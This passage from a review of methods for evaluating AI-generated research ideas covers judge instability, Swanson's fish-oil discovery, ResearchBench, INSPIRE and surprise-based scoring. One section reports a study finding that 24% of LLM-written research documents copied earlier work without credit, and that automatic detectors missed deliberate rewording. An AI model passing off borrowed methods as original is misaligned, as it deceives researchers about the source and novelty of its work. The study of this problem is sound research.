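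The overall result was steadier with the GPT judges. Their verdicts changed on 13% to 25% of the pairs, but the stronger system's share moved by at most 7 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A judge can therefore be unreliable about single ideas and still give a fairly stable comparison over 154 pairs, though that comparison can be wrong if the judge has a consistent bias.

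Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain errors. Nobody rated most of the machine-written ideas, and some may have been more novel than the researchers assumed, so a judge that correctly preferred one would have lost a point. To check the labels, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from the machine. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30, including 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. This makes a large error in the labels unlikely, but it is one person's opinion, and the test contains five times as many pairs. The assumption that the human ideas are more novel also becomes less safe with generators stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

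If two prompts lead a judge to opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is newer, so the instability shows up even if the labels are wrong. The accuracy figures, including the finding that plain prompts beat purpose-built judges on machine-generated ideas, depend on the labels.

### Looking for the source

The people in these studies mostly rated how novel an idea seemed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier paper, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed significantly from earlier work. None of these documents acknowledged its source.

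The sample is small, at 12 out of 50 documents, so the true share for such systems could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. It could also be higher, because the experts may have missed some sources. The systems are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may copy less.

The systems that wrote the documents had built-in checks, but these missed the copying. Gupta and Pruthi also deliberately had a language model plagiarise ideas, and found that automatic detectors were inadequate at catching it. Such detectors look mainly for shared wording, but a model can reword every sentence while keeping the method.

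A reader or judge model may rate an idea as novel only because it doesn't know the paper the idea came from. Asking for the closest earlier work and a step-by-step comparison produces an answer that can be checked. OpenNovelty does this for papers, and researchers could run it on the 50 documents to see how many of the experts' twelve it finds.

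## Scoring non-obvious connections

An idea may be worthless even if a search finds no earlier source for it. Nobody has written that barley flowers early beside roads with a prime number of lamps, because the idea is absurd. Probably nobody has written that street lamps make one particular barley variety flower early in one particular Danish village either, because anyone who knows about day length would expect it. Both ideas would pass a perfect novelty check. A non-obvious connection links pieces of knowledge that specialists had not thought to join, and to be useful it must also hold up when tested.

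### Swanson's fish oil

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, showed in 1986 that such links can go unnoticed in published papers. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers narrow too much in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a biomedical search tool, recounts that the Raynaud's literature contained a few reports of patients with unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. Swanson then looked through papers about these blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that fish oil reduces platelet clumping, which tends to be high in Raynaud's patients. Swanson, who was not a physician and had no new data, proposed that fish oil might help these patients.

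In this pattern, A (fish oil) affects B (blood viscosity), B affects C (Raynaud's), and no paper connects A with C. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, they arise when two groups of researchers work unaware of each other. Swanson also used the approach to link magnesium with migraine. In open discovery, a researcher starts with C alone and searches for an A. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects a link between a particular A and C and looks for Bs that would connect them.

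*MKEM*, a paper on a later text-mining method, notes that the links depend largely on form, whatever A, B and C mean. This makes the pattern easy to automate, but it also produces many useless connections. For example, diet affects body weight, and body weight affects many diseases, so the pattern connects every diet with many diseases. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* started with 1,852 possible linking terms for Raynaud's in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, and judged at most 8% useful.

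### Replaying old discoveries

Researchers who automated the pattern often used Swanson's own cases as the answer key. They gave a program only papers from before 1986 and checked how high it ranked fish oil as a candidate treatment for Raynaud's. In *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, fish oil ranked 141st when the program used every linking term, and 45th when it removed unhelpful terms and used a different ranking rule. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* repeated the test with Raynaud's, magnesium for migraine, and the drug indomethacin for Alzheimer's disease.

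*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports much lower ranks. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared links and 1,512th when it used a statistical measure of their relevance. Those lists included known relationships as well as implied ones, so the ranks aren't comparable with 45th. The paper also argues that reproducing Swanson's discoveries is a poor test, because it presumes that he found relevant links in the one correct way, and he had not used open discovery in these cases. Some of the candidates ranked above fish oil might have been right too. Developers know the famous answers, so they can keep adjusting a program until fish oil ranks higher.

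A broader time split uses every link that papers first reported after a chosen date instead of the famous cases, as TruthHypo does for genes, chemicals and diseases. This supplies thousands of answers, but it favors obvious connections. Many specialists probably expected a link that several laboratories report within a year or two. A program that simply paired the most studied genes with the most studied diseases might score well.

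Matching open-ended hypotheses to later papers is harder still. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) used an automated judge to count how many machine-written hypotheses had a concrete connection with later literature. Of the 1,176 versions from its own system, 74 did (6.3%). Claude Opus 5 had a lower rate, but only 15 of its 131 proposals got past the search step that looks for related papers, compared with 355 of the 1,176. *DiscoveryRSI* partly attributes this to the format of Claude's proposals, in which notes on sources and revisions could crowd out the science in the excerpt the program read. A low score may therefore reflect a proposal's format more than its ideas.

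### ResearchBench

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, built a large test around the idea of joining separate pieces of knowledge, and Liu and colleagues published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They model a hypothesis as

h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)

where *b* is the background, meaning a research question and a survey of existing methods, and each *i* is an inspiration, a piece of knowledge that a published paper can stand for. Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background is a network built from layers of logistic regression, and the inspiration is the chain rule, which gives the derivative of one function applied to another. The hypothesis is that the chain rule can show how to adjust every layer's settings to reduce the network's error.

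They then split the probability of reaching a hypothesis into steps:

P(h | b) ≈ product over j of P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) × P(hⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, iⱼ)

Here *I* is the whole literature and hⱼ₋₁ is the partial hypothesis before step *j*. The first factor is the chance of finding the right inspiration, and the second is the chance of combining it correctly with what the model already has. Suppose the barley hypothesis needs one paper on lamplight and one on warm nights. If a model finds the right paper 45% of the time and combines it correctly 50% of the time, it completes both steps with probability (0.45 × 0.5)², or about 5%.

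Liu and colleagues argue that a model that perfectly finds inspirations, composes hypotheses and ranks them would perfectly solve discovery as a whole. That follows only if hypotheses come from combining papers, but some start from unpublished observations, such as the barley's lead shrinking when the lamps failed.

The benchmark covers 1,386 papers from 2024 onwards in 12 disciplines, from cell biology to law. A language model extracted each paper's question, background, inspirations and hypothesis, taking the inspirations from works the paper cites. Five doctoral students checked 62 papers and found errors in about 18%, including major errors in about 8%.

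For each paper, the model under test chooses from 75 candidates, of which two or three are true inspirations. The decoys come from three distances:

- papers that the target paper cites, or that have similar titles
- other papers in the same discipline
- papers from unrelated disciplines

The model sees titles and abstracts in five groups of 15, picks three from each group, then narrows those 15 picks to three. GPT-4o did best of twelve models, with 45.65% of the true inspirations among its final three, compared with 4% for random picks. Since each paper has two or three inspirations, about one of GPT-4o's three picks was right. Its rate ranged from 35% in physics to 75% in energy science. Removing papers from before July 2024 hardly changed the result, so memorization is unlikely to explain it.

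About 95% of the model's wrong picks were the decoys closest to the question, although the prompt had said that good inspirations were probably unlike the question. (If the published percentages are shares of 25 decoys, they imply more picks than the procedure allows, so only their proportions are safe to use.) In a sample of 100 failures across the models, 56 came from judging papers by overlapping words in the title or abstract, and 23 came from missing helpful papers in other disciplines that used different terms.

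Liu and colleagues consider the overall result surprising because an inspiration is supposed to be something nobody knew was related to the question, but their procedure doesn't check that. Two of their cases, which Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2026) reproduce in *TCA-SIR*, look like ordinary follow-up work. One asks how to design a lithium-sulfur battery electrode that stops compounds called polysulfides from escaping, and the true inspiration is a paper about a battery layer that traps them. The other asks how to improve the helium cooling tank for an instrument on the XRISM satellite, and the inspiration is a test report on the helium tank of its predecessor. A competent engineer would start with those papers. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model recognises useful earlier work, which is valuable, but some of that work is obvious.

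Decoys can also be good inspirations that the authors happened not to use. Yang, who also worked on ResearchBench, and Bing (2026) concede this in *MOOSE-Star* about decoys they chose in a similar way. They defend the citation as the most reliable label available because it records what the authors credited, but a model that picks a better paper than the authors did still loses the point.

The 2024 models were weaker on the other two tasks. When Liu and colleagues gave models the true inspirations and asked for a hypothesis, the best model, Qwen Plus, earned 57% of the available marks for reproducing the paper's key points. In the ranking task, a model compared the real hypothesis with each of 15 alternatives twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 82% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B picked a different hypothesis on 92% of the pairs when the order changed.

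Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani reran the retrieval task in July 2026 on 240 papers. They trained a model to write down the principle that carries over from a candidate paper to the problem. For example, an engineer designing a bridge could borrow from bone the idea of a stiff shell around a light lattice. Llama 3.1 8B found 37.1% of the inspirations when asked directly and 48.1% after this training. Without the training, asking it to write out abstract principles lowered its score to between 19% and 30%. The improvement looks real, but they used a 2024 model because its training data had to end before the benchmark's papers appeared.

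All of these scores also depend on the candidate list. Choosing among 75 candidates is still much like taking an exam, because the right answers are among the options.

### Searching without a list

*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has models search for papers instead of choosing from a list. Each of its 476 cases is based on an influential computer science paper, the target. The model reads a description of the problem with the solution removed, searches for papers that were public at least three months before the target, and submits a ranked list of up to ten. The answer key contains earlier works that the target cites and that language models judged to have contributed to it.

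| Model | Found at least one | Share of all key papers found | Saw none during its search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.3% | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 15.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 12.2% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40.3% | 8.2% | 52.5% |

Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than GPT-4o, found a smaller share of the key papers with ten picks than GPT-4o did with three. The fields and answer keys differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that the list made the task much easier in ResearchBench. Opus 5 usually found one relevant paper but rarely the whole set. It found three or more in 32% of the cases that had that many, and five or more in 7%.

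Ding and colleagues also measured where the models lost marks, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for important papers near the top of the list. If Opus 5 had perfectly chosen and ordered papers from everything its searches turned up, it would have scored 0.48. Its actual choice of papers lowered the score to 0.39, and the order it put them in lowered it further to 0.28. The largest loss, more than half the scale, came from its searches, which missed most of the useful papers. A model can't form a hypothesis that needs a distant paper if it doesn't search in that paper's vocabulary. As in ResearchBench, a promising paper that the authors didn't use scores zero.

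### Unusual combinations of journals

Another approach ignores whether a connection matches a paper and measures how rare it is. Brian Uzzi and colleagues did this for 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). They listed every pair of journals in each paper's references, then compared how often papers cited the two journals together with how often they would if someone shuffled the references at random:

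z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose papers have cited a plant physiology journal together with a lighting engineering journal 20 times, and shuffling gives 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Then z = (20 − 50)/10 = −3, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. If the barley paper cites five journals, it has ten pairs, which might score −3, 2, 5, 8, 10, 14, 20, 25, 30 and 40. Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper by its median, here 12, and its tenth percentile, here −3, so the barley paper is mostly conventional with one unusual pairing. Papers that combined a very conventional median with an unusual tenth percentile were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited.

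The median matters because it filters out noise. References picked at random would score near zero throughout, giving an unusual tail but no conventional core. But citations measure attention, and the finding is a correlation across published papers, which had already passed their authors' and reviewers' judgment. If the measure were used to score machine-written hypotheses, a model could easily game it by adding one lighting journal to its references. The measure is also coarse, because Swanson's connection wouldn't look unusual if papers on fish oil and on Raynaud's appeared in the same general medical journal.

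### Changes in a model's belief

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, cite later work by Feng Shi and James Evans, who found that improbable combinations often predict impact, and use it to justify a measure of surprise. Their system gets a dataset and no question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, and asks a language model what it believes before and after seeing the result. If the model answers *n* times each way, and says "true" *k₁* times before and *k₂* times after, then

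belief before = (1 + k₁) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

A surprise occurs when the averages of the earlier and later probability distributions are on opposite sides of 0.5. The size of the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the later distribution is from the earlier one.

Suppose the hypothesis is that warm nights make barley more sensitive to lamplight, and *n* is 10. The model answers "true" twice before the test and nine times after it. Its belief rises from 3/12 = 0.25 to 12/22 = 0.55, a surprise of 2.43. For a second hypothesis, that road salt delays flowering, the model answers "true" eight times before the test and once after it. Its belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the surprise is also 2.43. The refuted hypothesis gets the same score as the confirmed one. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn something, but it means that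 a count of surprises can't be used as a count of good hypotheses. In AutoDiscovery's results, more of the surprises went from belief to disbelief than the other way.

The threshold at 0.5 is also crude. A fall from 0.58 to 0.45 counts, while a rise from 0.58 to 0.77 doesn't.

Agarwal and colleagues gave the system 500 tries on each of 21 datasets, and it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with postgraduate science or engineering degrees were also surprised by 67% of the hypotheses it flagged as surprising. That figure was 11% when the researchers steered the search by asking the model whether a hypothesis surprised it, and 15% when they asked whether it was interesting. This is good evidence that comparing beliefs before and after works better than asking for an opinion. However, people rated the hypotheses from every method about equally interesting and useful.

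Whether a result is surprising also depends on the information the model already has, and the original system did not take its own earlier findings into account. After finding that lamplight speeds up barley's development, it could count the same effect as a surprise again in a slightly different group of plots. In the follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed experts some of the system's surprises alongside its most similar earlier findings. The experts judged the earlier findings relevant to 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

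The team then gave the model up to 25 related findings before asking for its initial belief, and counted a surprise only if the belief moved by at least 0.3. The number of surprises fell by 37.5%. This is a net figure, although the paper describes that share as spurious. The extra information removed 53.5% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Rewarding the search for finding surprises that met the new test made no consistent difference. The search improved, by about 31%, only when the team also discarded near-duplicates and ideas that earlier findings could explain, and steered it toward unfamiliar areas.

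Students at the University of Washington tried the system on materials science data in the spring of 2026. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) reports that the system suggested routine diagnostic tests might themselves speed up the ageing of lithium batteries. This lead is interesting, but it rests on a correlation, and only a controlled experiment could confirm it. On 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations, about half of the system's hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. It did much better on real reactor measurements, producing about 15 possible leads. The students concluded that the simulated numbers had distorted the system's measure of surprise, so surprise can come from strange data as well as from a real discovery.

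### Hindsight and noise

Good connections tend to look obvious in hindsight. Anyone who reads that Raynaud's patients have thick blood and that fish oil thins it can see at once that fish oil might help them, and may wonder why nobody made the connection before 1986. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told about an outcome judged it more probable than those he didn't tell, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Language models trained on papers published after a connection was made have a similar problem, and the usual controls on contamination address only part of it.

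Hindsight can slant a benchmark's questions as well as the background in a rediscovery test. One question in ResearchBench is how to design a tunable, sensitive, multi-band terahertz absorber that is easy to fabricate. The paper behind it reports a tunable, easily processed film with three absorption bands.

Rewarding distant connections to correct for hindsight also rewards noise. Yang and Bing put the scientific literature at about ten million papers, which gives about 5 × 10¹³ possible pairs and about 10²¹ ordered triples. Scientists have tried almost none of them, so almost any random combination is new and far-fetched. If one untried pair in a million were worth testing, a program that chose pairs only for their distance would need a million tests, on average, to find one.

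Giving outside specialists the same question and papers would measure how obvious a connection is without hindsight. Somebody could do this for Co-Scientist's phage result. If none of twenty specialists proposes the connection, probably fewer than 14% of such specialists would have thought of it, since with a higher share, at least one person would propose it in at least 95% of such panels. This test is expensive, and it needs a question whose answer isn't yet public.

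*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) uses a cheaper method, asking lead authors what inspired their papers and having them correct a reconstruction. This should produce better labels than citations alone, because a finished paper often hides how its ideas came together. In hindsight, though, authors may also remember a neater path than the one they took.

### Requiring surprise and confirmation

The most natural way to filter out noise is to require that a connection be both surprising and confirmed by a result. The absurd idea about prime numbers of lamps would fail because no result confirms it, and the idea about one village would fail because everyone expected it. Swanson's proposal would count only after a successful trial of fish oil.

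The difficulty is that confirmed surprises are the results most likely to be false. Take the barley trial described earlier, which detects a real effect 60% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time. For an idea with a 30% chance of being right, a positive result raised the chance to 84%. For a far-fetched idea with a 1% chance, it becomes

0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.11

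So about nine in ten such "discoveries" would be errors. A second, independent success would raise the chance that the effect is real to 59%, and a third would raise it to 95%. A benchmark that requires surprising hypotheses therefore also has to require replication, and more of it for more surprising ideas. Searching for hundreds of effects in one dataset makes the problem worse, because a single quirk in the data can support many hypotheses, and rerunning the analysis on the same data would reproduce the quirk.

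A surprise score also depends on whose predictions it uses. If a model lacks a textbook fact, finding that fact in the data will count as a surprise, so a less knowledgeable model would register more surprises than a more knowledgeable one. Benchmark makers could avoid this by scoring every system against the predictions of one fixed panel of people or models, recorded before any test. The panel would need to see the earlier literature, or findings that were already published could count as surprises.

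Even a surprising result that replicates well may not matter. Another group of Washington students found that polymers seem to break a decades-old rule about where two methods of estimating an atom's charge disagree most. They found no published explanation, and the pattern may well be real, but a surprise score doesn't measure whether it is worth a year of research.
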